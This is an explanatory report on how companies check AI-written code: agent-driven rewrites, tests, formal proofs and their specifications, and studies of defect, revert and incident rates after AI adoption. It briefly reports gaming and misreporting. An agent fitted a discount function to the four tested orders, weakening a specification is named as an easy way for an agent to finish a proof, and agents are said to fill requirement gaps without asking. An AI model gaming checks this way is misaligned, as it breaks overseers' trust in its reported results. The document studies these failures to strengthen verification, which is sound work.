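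*The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that GitHub published 135 releases during the rewrite. Releasing the new code in small pieces makes faults easier to trace, because little has changed since the last working version. Users also try each piece long before the whole is finished. Sumner preferred to replace everything at once, because a gradual rewrite needs temporary code to connect the old and new parts.

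Jovanović points out that no person read all 800,000 lines, so confidence in the result depends heavily on the tests. GitHub advertised the project as maintaining code quality, but that is weaker evidence than Bun's list of what broke.

### Faults that need no specification

A program is allocated memory and releases it after use. If the program keeps using memory it has released, it may read or overwrite data that now belongs to something else. As with a crash, a tool can recognise this error without a specification.

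Such errors don't always cause a crash, and some corrupt data unnoticed. Bun's developers therefore run their tests with a sanitizer, a tool that checks how the program uses memory and stops it when it detects an illegal use. Rust has a similar effect. The lower limit on file names exposed an old mistake, copied by Claude from the Zig code, that could make the program write past the end of a list. The Rust version stops when this happens, whereas the Zig version on Linux or macOS would have overwritten whatever came next in memory.

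Memory leaks, where a program doesn't release memory it has finished using, are also easy to recognise. When Bun's developers had the old version build the same project 2,000 times, its memory use grew to 6,745 megabytes and was still rising. The new version's memory use levelled off at about 609 megabytes.

After the rewrite, Bun's developers set up a fuzzer that runs around the clock and tests every parser in Bun (the parts that read program code and settings files). The fuzzer is coverage-guided, which means it keeps any input that reaches code earlier inputs missed and tries variations of it. It sends each bug to Claude, which writes a fix and reproduces the fault, and a person reviews the pull request. By July, the fuzzer had run the parsers 100 billion times, leading to around 15 pull requests.

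In that arrangement, the fuzzer finds the bugs and Claude helps to fix them. Claude also found memory errors by reading code during the rewrite. In one case, the new code left another component to close a connection later but freed the connection's memory immediately. The component would have used the freed memory and then tried to free it again. The code compiled cleanly, but one of the copies of Claude reviewing it caught the mistake before the merge.

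### Business systems with fewer tests

Bun and the Copilot runtime had unusually good tests for this kind of work. So does Git, the program that most developers use to track changes to code. Scott Chacon describes a project that uses agents to rebuild Git in Rust, with its more than 42,000 existing tests as the standard. But a company's 20-year-old invoicing system may have few tests or none.

*Specification Portability Across LLM Development Agents* (Grynets, Ilchuk and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to move 1,006 files of database code from Oracle to PostgreSQL, a free alternative. The system first turned each file into a specification, then generated new code from it. It produced new code for 623 files, of which 380 ran successfully. About 85% of the files that define tables completed the first step, while files containing procedures were harder.

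Even the 380 that ran may give wrong results. The study's other measures, used in later experiments, check the new code's grammar and how closely it resembles a reference version, but not whether a monthly sales report still gives the same totals. A company could find out by loading the same data into both databases and running the same reports. A similar comparison could reveal missing rules in a migration like the one by Alves and colleagues.

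If the old system has too few tests, an agent can write more and take the expected values from the old program. Taking expected values from the code was a serious weakness when the code was new and possibly wrong, but here the company wants to keep the current behaviour. For the same reason, mutation testing works well for finding gaps in the tests before a migration. The hard part is thinking of the situations to test. Engineer's Codex warns that agents tend to miss an old system's hidden behaviour, such as an undocumented special price for one customer.

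### How much business work is migration?

There is no good estimate of how much business programming is migration rather than new rules. Past shares would be a poor guide, because rewrites used to cost too much. Sumner writes that without agents, Bun would have stayed in Zig and its developers would have gone on fixing bugs one at a time. Engineer's Codex lists Shopify, X and Discord among the companies that have since rewritten large programs or begun to. A company could estimate its own share of migration work by checking, for each of last year's requests, whether an existing program already gave the right answer.

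Many requests would fall partly into both groups. If the company with 2,000 employees introduces double pay on public holidays, the old payroll program no longer gives the right answer for payslips that include holiday hours. Suppose 3,000 of the 52,000 do. The old and new programs should still agree on the other 49,000, and a difference in any of those is probably a regression. Someone at the company has to decide the right pay for the 3,000, including whether a night worker's premium also doubles.

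## Would formal proof succeed where tests fail?

Comparing 52,000 payslips, or checking thousands of invented invoices, still leaves most possible inputs untried. Formal verification can cover all of them. Someone writes the specification in logic, and a person or an agent writes a program and a proof that the program meets the specification for every allowed input. A checker rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow.

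Take a function that moves money between two accounts:

```
def transfer(from_balance, to_balance, amount):
    return from_balance - amount, to_balance + amount
```

Suppose the specification is that a transfer leaves the total unchanged:

new_from + new_to = from_balance + to_balance

The proof takes one line of algebra. Adding the two results gives (from_balance − amount) + (to_balance + amount), and the amounts cancel whatever their values. But here is another function that meets the specification:

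```
def transfer(from_balance, to_balance, amount):
    return from_balance, to_balance
```

If the specification requires only that the total of the two balances stay the same, the checker will accept a proof for a transfer function that moves nothing, or one that moves the money in the wrong direction. A second condition, new_from = from_balance − amount, rules out both. The specification still lets a customer with $50 send $80, or send minus $80, which takes money from the other account. The company has to decide whether to allow overdrafts, and somebody has to think to rule out negative amounts.

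### The argument for proofs

Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues, mostly from Stanford University, argue in *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests* that coding benchmarks should require proofs as well as passed tests. Their argument is partly empirical, partly statistical and partly mathematical.

Each round of stronger tests on benchmarks such as SWE-bench has exposed more wrong code. About a third of the HumanEval solutions that had passed the original tests failed a larger suite.

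Tests often miss rare bugs. If a program fails on a share ε of inputs and a tester picks k inputs at random, the program passes every test with probability (1 − ε)^k. So 1,000 random tests have about a 90% chance of missing a bug that affects one input in 10,000. Good testers choose their inputs deliberately, but this helps only with the faults they think of. A bug remained in Java's standard binary search for nearly a decade because it appeared only on lists larger than anyone had tested.

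Amrollahi and colleagues accept that better tests could close many of these gaps. Their mathematical argument starts from Dijkstra's point that no finite test suite can rule out a bug on an untested input. They add that some questions about programs are undecidable. Turing proved, for example, that no algorithm can tell for every program whether it will ever stop. A proof checker doesn't have to answer such questions for every program, because it only checks a proof supplied for one program.

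A finite test suite can't cover every input, and this is the strongest reason to want proofs. Undecidability is a weaker reason, because it also limits the search for proofs, and a function like `transfer` clearly terminates. Requiring a proof for all inputs would also block the shortcut described earlier, in which an agent fitted its discount function to the four orders in the tests, because no valid proof could show that such a function is correct for all orders.

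### Six bugs from SWE-bench

Amrollahi and colleagues tested their idea on six real bugs from SWE-bench, two each from sympy, scikit-learn and the astronomy library astropy. They rewrote the relevant logic in Lean, a programming language that can also check proofs, and wrote a specification for each bug. The human fix met the specification in all six cases, and the old code failed it on a specific input. The median length was 28 lines of Lean.

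One sympy function should produce the rearrangements of a list in which no item keeps its place. The old code compared each candidate with the sorted list instead of the original, so for the list 1, 0 it accepted 1, 0 itself. The specification requires every accepted candidate to differ from the original list in every position. A function that rejected every candidate would also meet it, like the transfer that moves nothing. The researchers point this out and say they aimed each specification at a single bug.

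The researchers chose the six cases from about 20 attempts and left out some that relied on assumptions that didn't hold elsewhere in the project. The comparison is also unfair to tests. The old code passed the tests that existed before anyone reported the bug, whereas the researchers wrote their specifications from the report. Every SWE-bench task includes a test written with the same knowledge, which also catches the bug. The six cases are good evidence that people can express ordinary bugs in formal logic, but not that a company would have written the right specification before anyone reported the bug.

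In a second experiment, two models wrote small Lean programs and then tried to prove them right or wrong, with up to 50 attempts at each. On the 189 tasks in the Verina benchmark, Claude Opus 4.6 proved 15% of its programs right and none wrong. Another 60% passed their tests, but the model could not prove them right or wrong. Amrollahi and colleagues think most of those were correct, so the 60% mainly reflects the model's difficulty writing proofs.

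### Models have become much better at proofs

Proving used to be models' weakest step. *VERINA* (Ye et al., 2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 wrote correct code for 72.6% of the tasks but valid proofs for only 4.9%. Models did better in Dafny, a language whose automatic solver fills in many proof steps. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) reports a score of 89.2% for Claude Opus on 782 Dafny tasks.

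The next table shows how much results have changed. The later figures come from *Eureka* (2026) for Verina, *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) for the vericoding benchmark, *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) for CLEVER, and *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues, 2026) for VeriContest. In CLEVER, the model has to write the specification, the program and the proofs.

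| Benchmark | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Verina, 189 tasks | o3: 4.9% | Four agent systems: at least 84.7% each |
| Vericoding, 423 of the Lean tasks | GPT-5: 22.5% | GPT-5.4: 60.3% |
| CLEVER, 161 tasks | Best system: 1 task | Claude Opus 4.6: 59 tasks |
| VeriContest, about 1,000 tasks | GPT-5.5: 13.95% | Claude Opus 5.5: 100% |

Much of the gain comes from letting the models work as agents. GPT-5.4 solved only 24.6% of the vericoding tasks without reasoning or tools. On VeriContest, GPT-5.5 had a single attempt in a different proof system, while Claude Opus 5.5 could submit each proof up to 40 times, but the checker accepted 71% of its proofs at the first submission. The median proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20.

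Some of the remaining failures come from faults in the benchmarks. According to Harmonic's *Aristotle Learns to Code*, the company's system proved 160 of the specifications in the Verina benchmark correct and 23 false.

Larger programs are harder to prove correct. In *AutoSpec*, Li and Wang (2026) gave agents 159 Rust programs, with a limit of 100 tool calls for each. Claude Opus 5.5 proved 73.0% of them, but only half of the 66 larger ones, which averaged 289 lines. Even those are far smaller than Bun or an invoicing system. But agents do well when people have already built most of a large proof. In *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026), agents solved 93 to 100 of 100 tasks drawn from whole Lean projects, though some of the proofs relied on extra assumptions that a stricter check would disallow.

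### What a proof leaves out

A proof applies to a mathematical model of the program, and the model may differ from what the computer does. Li and Wang translate Rust into Lean and treat decimal numbers as exact. That makes the proofs easier, but a proof about exact shares of an invoice wouldn't reveal the three cents that rounding lost in the earlier example. A proof that assumed integers of unlimited size would have missed the bug in Java's binary search, where a sum could be too large for the computer to store. Serbanuta and colleagues keep the computer's limits in their model, so a number that grows too large counts as a failure.

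Other faults lie in code that nobody has proved. Agents wrote lean-zip, a file compression library, and proved that decompressing a compressed file gives back the original for any data under a gigabyte. (That theorem alone would also hold for two functions that left the data unchanged.) kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how Claude tested the library with 105 million fuzzing runs and found no memory errors in the proved code. But Claude also found that a 156-byte file could crash the unproved code that reads archive headers, and that Lean's own supporting code could write past the end of its allotted memory.

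The proof checker can also have faults, though they seem to be rare. In September 2026, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* presented a few lines of nonsense that Lean had marked as correct. This happened only because the proof relied on Lean's compiler, which split a piece of text differently from Lean's logic. The kernel, the small core that checks proofs, was not at fault. Lean's developers fixed the bug within days, and Serbanuta and colleagues accept no proof that relies on the compiler.

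### Is the specification right?

For a business, the main objection to formal proof is that it shows only that the code matches its specification, and the specification may be wrong. *From Natural Language to Verified C* (2026) describes a system that generates both the code and the specification, and acknowledges that its proofs don't establish that the specification fully captures the original request. If an agent translates the refund sentence into logic and mistakenly counts the 30 days from the order, it can prove that its program always applies that rule, even though the program will refuse customers who are entitled to refunds.

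People make such mistakes too. Sosso and colleagues found errors in 80 of CLEVER's 161 specifications, all written by people, and CLEVER's creators accepted every finding. In 15 of them, the specification used "and" where it needed "if". That is like writing "the customer is a member and gets 10% off" instead of "if the customer is a member, they get 10% off". No program can satisfy the first version for a customer who isn't a member. Other errors made the specifications too lax. Claude Opus 4.6 proved programs correct in 34 of the faulty tasks. Another 13 task descriptions had a second defensible reading that the specification didn't allow.

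In *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation*, Qian, Dong and colleagues (2026) measured how often a proved program does what was requested. For each of 400 short requests in four common programming languages, models wrote a specification and then a program to match it. With the best method, 361 of Claude Sonnet 5's programs passed the checker, but only 262 of those had specifications that covered the whole request. The other 99, or 27%, were proved against incomplete specifications, although the automatic scoring may have failed to recognize some complete ones. When people supplied the specifications, 391 of the model's programs passed.

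A model may also copy a program's mistake into the specification, as it does with tests. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, gave models a requirement and a program without telling them whether the program was correct. With GPT-5.5's specifications, the checker accepted 126 of 500 correct programs and 33 of 903 incorrect ones. Acceptance raised the odds that a program was correct about sevenfold, but three quarters of the correct programs failed. For 27 of the 33 incorrect programs that passed, the specification had copied the program's error. The researchers had switched off the model's reasoning and relied on an automatic prover with a 30-second limit, so current agents may do better.

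### Reading and testing a specification

Amrollahi and colleagues reply that a specification is easier to review than a test suite because it is a single statement of what the program should do, and its meaning is clear even if reviewers disagree about whether it is what they want. This is true of a short rule such as "debits equal credits", but many specifications are longer. In *AutoSpec*, they averaged 87 lines of Lean for programs averaging 171 lines of Rust. The manager who decides on refunds probably can't read Lean, and an agent may introduce a mistake when it translates the specification into plain English.

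Another reply is that people can test a specification before proving anything. A good specification accepts right results and rejects wrong ones. Here are four possible results of moving $10 from an account with $100 to another with $50.

| New balances | Right? | Total unchanged | Total unchanged and sender pays $10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $90 and $60 | Yes | Accepts | Accepts |
| $100 and $50 | No | Accepts | Rejects |
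| $110 and $40 | No | Accepts | Rejects |
| $90 and $50 | No | Rejects | Rejects |

The second row reveals the flaw in the specification that allows a transfer to move nothing. VeriContest checks specifications this way, and GPT-5.5 wrote acceptable ones for 48% of the problems. Serbanuta and colleagues used the same examples to check 658 of the specifications they translated into their own system. Agents reviewed the others, checking only a sample in some cases, and found none that were wrong.

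Low scores on such checks can mislead when the check requires a proof, because a correct specification can fail if no proof is found. *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 28% of the specifications written by the best model of late 2025 passed. But when experts wrote the specifications, that model could prove that they accepted all the right examples in only 30% of cases.

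The examples are expected values, so someone at the company still has to supply them. None of the four rows involves an overdraft, and both specifications would allow one. Unlike ordinary tests, a proof covers every transfer once the company has settled the rule and someone has written it down correctly. The agent must not be able to edit the specification, since weakening it is an easy way to finish a proof. Serbanuta and colleagues reject any proof if a single character of the theorem has changed.

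### Which business software suits proof?

Ledgers suit formal proof well because their main rules are short, rarely change and apply to every transaction. Serbanuta and colleagues work for Asymptotic, which has used its prover since June 2026 on code for Solana, a blockchain that keeps a shared ledger. Permissions also suit formal proof. A rule that no employee may approve their own expenses has to hold for every combination of roles, and a tester could easily miss the case where a manager is also standing in for the finance director.

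Proof can also help when operations run at the same time. If two withdrawals of $80 from a $100 account arrive together, both may read the balance before either changes it, and both go through. Tests may never hit that timing, but a proof can cover every possible order of steps. *SeVerus* (2026) had agents rebuild proofs for Rust projects, including one for Raft, a method for keeping the same records on several computers. The best agent rebuilt the whole proof in 52 of 60 tasks. But people had already written the specifications, and Amrollahi and colleagues still list concurrent code among the main open problems.

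Large companies already use proved code in a few places. Lean (2026), a presentation from the project behind the Lean language, describes SampCert, which generates the random noise that hides individuals in statistical results. SampCert has more than 12,000 lines of proof, and Amazon uses it in AWS Clean Rooms, a service for analysing data that several companies share. It is a small component with an agreed mathematical definition. Microsoft is applying similar methods to cryptography, which also has components of this kind.

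Formal proof is poorly suited to pricing policy. An agent could prove that no discount makes a price negative, but not that the company wants to give the discount. Pricing rules also change often, and each new rule needs a new specification that someone must approve. At around a dollar per proof, that person's time would cost more than the proof. User interfaces are even harder to verify, because no formula captures whether customers understand the refund page.

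When code relies on an outside service, the proof has to assume how that service behaves. Suppose the shop asks its bank to pay a refund, gets no reply and asks again. An agent can prove the shop's code correct by assuming that the bank recognises repeated requests and pays only once. If the bank doesn't, the customer gets the money twice. The shop can check the assumption by sending the same request twice to the bank's test system.

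## What do code histories show about defects after AI adoption?

Tests, reviewers and proofs check code before customers depend on it. Code histories also record part of what happens afterwards, because version-control software saves every change to a project, including later fixes and removals. Researchers have used these records to look for signs that software got better or worse after AI began writing it. The records show real merges, unlike METR's study, in which maintainers made hypothetical merge decisions.

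### Defects per change and defects in total

Suppose a company merges 100 changes a month and 10 of them contain a defect. It then adopts coding agents, and the share of faulty changes falls from 10% to 8%. If the company now merges 200 changes a month, 16 of them contain a defect, which is 60% more than before. When the number of changes doubles, the share of faulty changes has to halve to keep their total the same.

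A manager deciding whether a person or an agent should build the next feature needs to know the number of defects per change. Customers and support staff have to deal with the total number of defects, although they also get the extra features.

A project's history doesn't record defects that nobody has noticed, so researchers count events that often follow a defect. One is a revert, which undoes an earlier merged change. Another is a later bug fix, which researchers usually recognise by words such as "fix" or "bug" in its description.

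Researchers use a method called SZZ (its inventors' initials) to find the change that caused a bug. They look up which earlier change last touched the lines that the bug fix altered. If the shop corrects `order_date` to `delivery_date` in its returns rule, SZZ traces the bug to the change that put `order_date` there.

| Measure | Why it may miss defects | Why it may count too many |
|---|---|---|
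| Reverts | Programmers often repair a fault with a new change instead | A company may revert sound code because its plans changed |
| Later bug fixes | Nobody may have reported the fault | The fixes may repair old bugs |
| SZZ | A fix that only adds lines has no earlier line to trace | The earlier code may have been right until the rule changed |

Counts of bug fixes have become harder to interpret because AI also finds bugs. *Copilot or Culprit?* (Liu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) covers 120,918 bug reports from 101 open-source projects. The share that involved AI rose from 0.7% in 2024 to 8.3% in the third quarter of 2026, and AI increasingly discovered the bugs. If agents find ten-year-old faults in a program, the project will record more fixes even if its new code is better than before.

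All three measures miss mistakes that nobody has recognised. If the shop's software mistakenly counts the return period from the order date, nobody will revert or fix the code until someone who knows the rule sees a return wrongly refused.

### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized company that sells software to other businesses set its engineers a target of using AI to double, within a year, the number of pull requests they merged each month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at the company from January 2024 to April 2026. The company did not limit how much they could use its AI coding tools. By the end of the study period, it was labelling about 90% of pull requests as AI-written.

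Developers who adopted AI early were already more productive than their colleagues, so comparing users with non-users would have exaggerated the effect. The researchers instead compared each developer's monthly output before and after adoption, then adjusted for the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. For example, if a developer's output grew by 50% while those colleagues' output grew by 20%, the increase due to AI would be 25%, since 1.5 / 1.2 = 1.25.

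Output rose from 21.2 pull requests per active developer per month to 44.3, or 2.09 times as many. The comparison within developers attributes an increase of about 1.5 times to AI. The rest came in months when everyone's output rose, and the study can't show how much of that AI caused. The median pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so developers weren't simply splitting their work into smaller pieces.

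Signs of problems after merging stayed flat. Reverts made up a slightly smaller share of pull requests than before AI adoption. In the week after merging an AI-written pull request, authors were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the company's code than after merging other pull requests. They were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature, so they may just have been busier. He et al. see evidence against a sudden drop in quality but say they can't rule out some harm to quality.

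Although the rates stayed flat, the number of pull requests per developer grew considerably. The table gives the study's estimates of this growth for each kind of pull request, with AI use at its April 2026 level.

| Kind of pull request | Growth per developer |
|---|---|
| All | 1.8 times |
| New features | 2.1 times |
| Bug fixes | 2.6 times |
| Reverts | 1.4 times |

Defects per change fell by about a fifth if measured by reverts, but rose by about 45% if measured by bug fixes. Even by reverts, total defects rose by 40%. Neither conclusion is certain. The additional fixes may have cleared a backlog of old bugs, which the researchers couldn't check without access to the company's bug tracker. They also identified fixes mainly by the titles of changes, and AI tools write more consistent titles than people do, which may have made fixes easier to identify.

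The revert figures also show only how many pull requests were reverts, not which changes they undid. A developer who reverted a colleague's faulty AI-written code would add to their own count. The study therefore doesn't show whether the company undid AI-written changes more often than other changes.

### Fewer people reading the code

The company's pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of human reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. Each reviewer's load doubled, and automated review took over much of the work.

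| Pull requests that received | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| A review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A review with a written comment by a person | 39% | 21% |
| An automated review | 19% | 84% |

Human reviewers approved about half of all pull requests without comment before and after AI adoption, but the number of such approvals by the typical reviewer roughly doubled.

This change makes the flat revert rate weak evidence of quality. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 proposed changes contain a defect. Reviewers stop 20 of these, and the company merges the other 30. Colleagues later notice and revert a third of them, or 10. Then review becomes less thorough, so reviewers stop only 10 and the company merges 40. Because fewer people know the code, colleagues notice and revert only a quarter of them, again 10. The revert rate is about 1% both times, but a third more defects have reached customers.

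He and colleagues argue that if lenient review had let in more faulty code, reverts and later fixes should have risen. This argument is reasonable for faults that crash a program or break a colleague's work, and it makes a sudden collapse in quality unlikely. It is less convincing for faults such as a wrong refund, which only someone who knows the policy would recognise. The automated reviewers may also have caught faults that people used to miss, but the study didn't measure this, and AI reviewers did little better than guessing on the hard cases in BOBA-Bench.

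Human reviewers also comment less on code in open-source AI projects than they used to. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) compared early 2024 with the period up to June 2026 in projects from 224 organisations. People still formally reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no detected AI use, but reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 46% of the earlier rate on those pull requests and to 36% of it on pull requests with traces of AI.

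Reviewers wrote fewer comments per line of code, which could mean that the code had become cleaner. But regular contributors were also submitting nearly three times as much code, so comments per line would have fallen even if reviewers had written as many comments as before.

### A census of agents' changes

*Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) searched for traces of AI agents in more than 180 million repositories, each holding a project's files and their history. For three agents, it used a simplified form of SZZ to check whether an agent had made the last change to a file before a person fixed a bug in it.

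If an agent made 30% of a project's changes, one would expect it to have made the change before about 30% of the human bug fixes. The researchers divided the actual share by the expected share and got 0.33 for Claude Code, 0.38 for OpenHands and 0.56 for Aider. A ratio of 0.33 means that an agent with 30% of the changes made the change before about 10% of the fixes.

Khosravani and Mockus think the choice of tasks is the likely reason the agents appeared to introduce far fewer bugs per change than people did. Developers seem to use these agents more for repairs and maintenance. In the same projects, 55.4% of Claude Code's changes were described as bug fixes, compared with 41.8% of people's changes. A small repair may offer fewer chances to introduce a bug than a new feature does.

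The measure also leaves out bugs that agents fix themselves. If an agent and a programmer worked in separate files, made equally many mistakes and each fixed only their own, no human bug fix would follow an agent's change. The agent's ratio would be zero even though its defect rate equaled the programmer's. Some of the agents' many bug fixes could also be repairs of their own mistakes.

Using files instead of individual lines seems to matter less than missing data. In a sample of 357 cases, the simplified method and ordinary SZZ agreed 99% of the time on whether a person or an agent had made the earlier change. But between 15% and 46% of the later changes are missing from the archive, so the last recorded change before a fix is often not the actual last change. The paper therefore describes these ratios as its weakest evidence on quality.

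Its figures on reverts are mixed. Projects reverted 1.1% of Claude Code's changes, compared with 1.6% of people's changes in the same projects. Aider's revert rate was also lower than people's, but OpenHands' was higher, at 1.38% compared with 1.03%.

### Ninety days after the merge

*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) covers 37,623 pull requests made by five AI products and by people from December 2024 to July 2025. For each merged pull request, Kraishan took the file it changed most and searched the next 90 days of that file's history for reverts.

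| Author | Merged pull requests compared | Revert rate |
|---|---|---|
| People | Baseline | 11.5% |
| OpenAI Codex | 17,756 | 6.1% |
| Claude Code | 267 | 10.5% |
| Cursor | 946 | 11.4% |
| GitHub Copilot | 2,094 | 12.5% |
| Devin | 2,185 | 14.5% |

Only Codex and Devin had revert rates that differed from people's by more than chance would explain. Codex's rate was lower and Devin's was higher. The combined rate for all five products is about 7.7%, well below the rate for people, but Codex wrote three quarters of those pull requests. The rate for the other four products is about 13%, slightly worse than for people. Any general claim about "AI code" therefore depends heavily on which products are in the sample.

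The products also differed widely on security. Kraishan searched pull requests for suspicious patterns, such as passwords written directly into the code, and found at least one in 1.6% of those from Cursor, 4.6% of those from people and 9.5% of those from Claude Code. Claude Code's pull requests had a median of 495 changed lines, compared with 52 for people's, so they typically had more code in which such a pattern could appear.

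The method inflates the revert rates for everyone, because a revert in the same file may have undone somebody else's change, and authors who work on busy files will look worse. The baseline for people comes from 810 repositories, which contained only 9,750 of the agents' pull requests. The revert comparison covers more than 23,000 agent pull requests, many from other projects, so some of Codex's advantage may come from the projects people used it on. Nobody assigned tasks at random, so developers may also have given Codex easier work. The products have changed a lot since July 2025.

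### Before and after adoption

Comparing a project with its own past avoids some of these problems. *From Conversation to Contribution* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared activity before and after the first recorded conversation in 608 open-source repositories whose histories included developers' conversations with AI coding tools.

The researchers found no broad deterioration in quality after AI adoption, although developers took longer to resolve reported issues. The average share of commits (saved sets of changes) described as bug fixes rose from 9.6% to 16.9%, but the average number of such commits per repository fell slightly, from 17.3 to 16.1. Their share rose because total activity had dropped from 19.2 commits a month to 7.7. Automated builds and tests failed about as often as before, 27.4% of the time compared with 29.1%.

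These projects provide weak evidence. Most had a single active contributor, and the typical project had no issues labelled as bugs in either period. The study also had no comparison group of similar projects without AI.

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared 806 repositories that had adopted the AI code editor Cursor with 1,380 similar ones that hadn't. Most of the adoptions were between August 2024 and March 2025. In the first month, adopters added three to five times as many lines of code as they otherwise would have, but the gain disappeared after two months.

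The effects on quality lasted longer. Warnings from static analysis, which looks for suspicious patterns without running the program, rose by 30%, and code complexity rose by 41%. Some increase in both is expected when there is more code, but the rise in complexity remained significant after the researchers adjusted for the pace of development. Projects also slowed down after warnings and complexity had built up.

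The Cursor study is good evidence that early adopters made their code harder to maintain, but only indirect evidence that customers met more faults, because warnings and complexity aren't defects. A warning may concern harmless code, and code that misreads a refund rule usually triggers no warning. In the experiments with inherited code, complexity was also a poor predictor of which later tasks agents would fail.

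### The kinds of mistake developers report

*AI-Generated Code Issues* (Tufano, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 87 kinds of issue that developers attributed to AI. The researchers searched public commit messages for changes that developers said fixed an AI tool's mistake, and confirmed 230. They also found 453 exchanges about mistakes in shared ChatGPT conversations and interviewed 20 people who use AI coding tools.

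The largest group, 38.8% of the cases, is code that does the wrong thing. In one voting program, Copilot sorted the poll options alphabetically for no reason. A test that only checked whether all the options appeared would have passed. When the problem was in a test, the most common fault in the commits and conversations was a wrong expected result.

Code that took a fundamentally wrong approach appeared 54 times in the conversations but only seven times in the commits, probably because developers notice most such mistakes before committing the code. The mistakes they catch never reach customers, so leaving them out doesn't distort a count of defects in production. But a low defect rate partly reflects developers' checking, and it could rise if they checked less. All but one of the interviewees said AI tools produce subtle bugs that are hard to spot by reading the code.

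Tufano and colleagues could identify a clear cause in 186 cases. In 67 of them (36%), the developer's request was incomplete or ambiguous. This fits the earlier evidence that agents often fill gaps in requirements without asking.

The catalogue can't show how common any of these issues is, because it doesn't count the AI-written changes that caused no trouble and it misses every fix whose author didn't mention AI. It also doesn't include a matching set of human mistakes. Eight of the 20 people interviewed thought many AI faults resemble those of human programmers.

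### Is there any evidence of a reduction?

Some evidence suggests that defects per change have fallen. Codex's revert rate was about half that of people, the census ratios were all well below one, and reverts grew more slowly than other pull requests at the company that set out to double its output. But each result could come from the choice of tasks, a change in how people review and repair code, or both. Most other comparisons showed little difference. The exceptions were Devin's and OpenHands' higher revert rates and the lasting rise in warnings and complexity after projects adopted Cursor.

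None of the studies shows that AI reduced total defects. At the company in the mandate study, AI multiplied output by 1.5 to 2.09. For total defects to stay the same, defects per pull request would have had to fall by about a third at the low end of that range and by more than half at the high end. Reverts per pull request fell by only about a fifth. Unless defects fell much more than reverts did, the company probably has more total defects than it would have had without AI, along with many more features.

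A company could get better evidence by randomly assigning similar requests to developers working with or without agents. It would then count the faults that staff and customers reported over the following year. Someone who knows the business rules would also check a sample of refunds or invoices from both groups to find mistakes that nobody had reported.

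## What do outages and delivery figures show?

Code histories record repairs, but not whether customers noticed the fault. Companies also track failed releases, outages and how long they take to fix, which is closer to what a business cares about. But most published figures come from surveys or from companies that sell tools to software teams.

### Google's survey of software teams

Every year, DORA, a research group at Google, surveys people who build software about how quickly and reliably their organisations release it. The 2025 survey had nearly 5,000 respondents, according to *How are developers using AI?* (Salva, 2025). People who used AI more reported that their organisations released software faster or more often, and they also reported more instability.

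Instability covers two rates, according to RedMonk's *DORA 2025* (2025). The change failure rate is the share of deployments (releases of a new version to users) that fail. The rework rate is the share of deployments that are unplanned and made necessary by a problem in production. If five of a company's 100 deployments in a month fail and eight are unplanned repairs, the rates are 5% and 8%. Like counts of reverts, both rates miss faults that nobody has noticed.

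In 2024, every 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with a 1.5% fall in throughput and a 7.2% fall in stability, according to TechTarget's *Google DORA*. In 2025, AI use was associated with higher throughput, but still with more instability. DORA changed its scale between the two surveys, so the figures don't show whether the link with instability became stronger or weaker.

Nathen Harvey, who leads DORA, told TechTarget that he would expect speed to improve before stability, because teams are always under pressure to move faster. Repeating the survey with the same measures would test that. DORA's May 2026 report instead covers the return on investment from AI. DevOps Paradox's *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (2026) mentions a dip in productivity during the first one to three months, before output rises.

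The 2025 estimates compare people with similar traits, workplaces and processes, but each person reported both their AI use and their team's results. Heavier users also reported better code quality, which is hard to reconcile with more failed releases unless something other than the code causes the failures or users misjudge the code's quality. RedMonk, whose clients include Google, doubts that employees can accurately report things like their own effectiveness.

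### Faros and the choice of denominator

Faros sells software that measures engineering teams. It based its 2026 figures on work records from 22,000 developers, not on their opinions. Faros' *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025* lists changes that the company associates with AI, including these.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Epics (large pieces of work, such as a whole feature) finished per developer | +66.2% |
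| Pull requests merged per developer | +16.2% |
| Bugs per developer | +54% |
| Production incidents per pull request | +242.7% |

If these averages applied to the same developers, bugs per pull request would have risen by about a third (1.54 / 1.162), while bugs per epic would have fallen by about 7% (1.54 / 1.662). Managers could therefore draw opposite conclusions from the same records, depending on whether they measure bugs per change or per finished feature.

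The rise in incidents is harder to dismiss. Pull requests also became 51.3% larger, but there were still more than twice as many incidents for the same amount of changed code. However, the percentage increase doesn't show how common incidents are. A rise from one to 3.4 per 10,000 pull requests would matter much less to most companies than a rise from one to 3.4 per 100. Some of the increase may also be due to companies starting to record smaller incidents.

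A different mix of companies could also explain part of the jump in Faros's figure for the increase in bugs per developer, from 9% in its 2025 data to 54% in its newer data. Between the same two datasets, the increase in merged pull requests per developer fell from 98% to 16.2%. Faros attributes a similar shift in the size of pull requests to the datasets' different make-up.

Even when the data cover the same companies throughout, a company may also launch riskier products, win more customers or cut staff when it adopts AI. Suppose a company with 100 developers and 200 reported bugs a month lays off 20 developers. If it still gets 200 bug reports a month, bugs per developer have risen by 25%, although the software is no worse. In a simple before-and-after comparison, all such changes would look like effects of AI.

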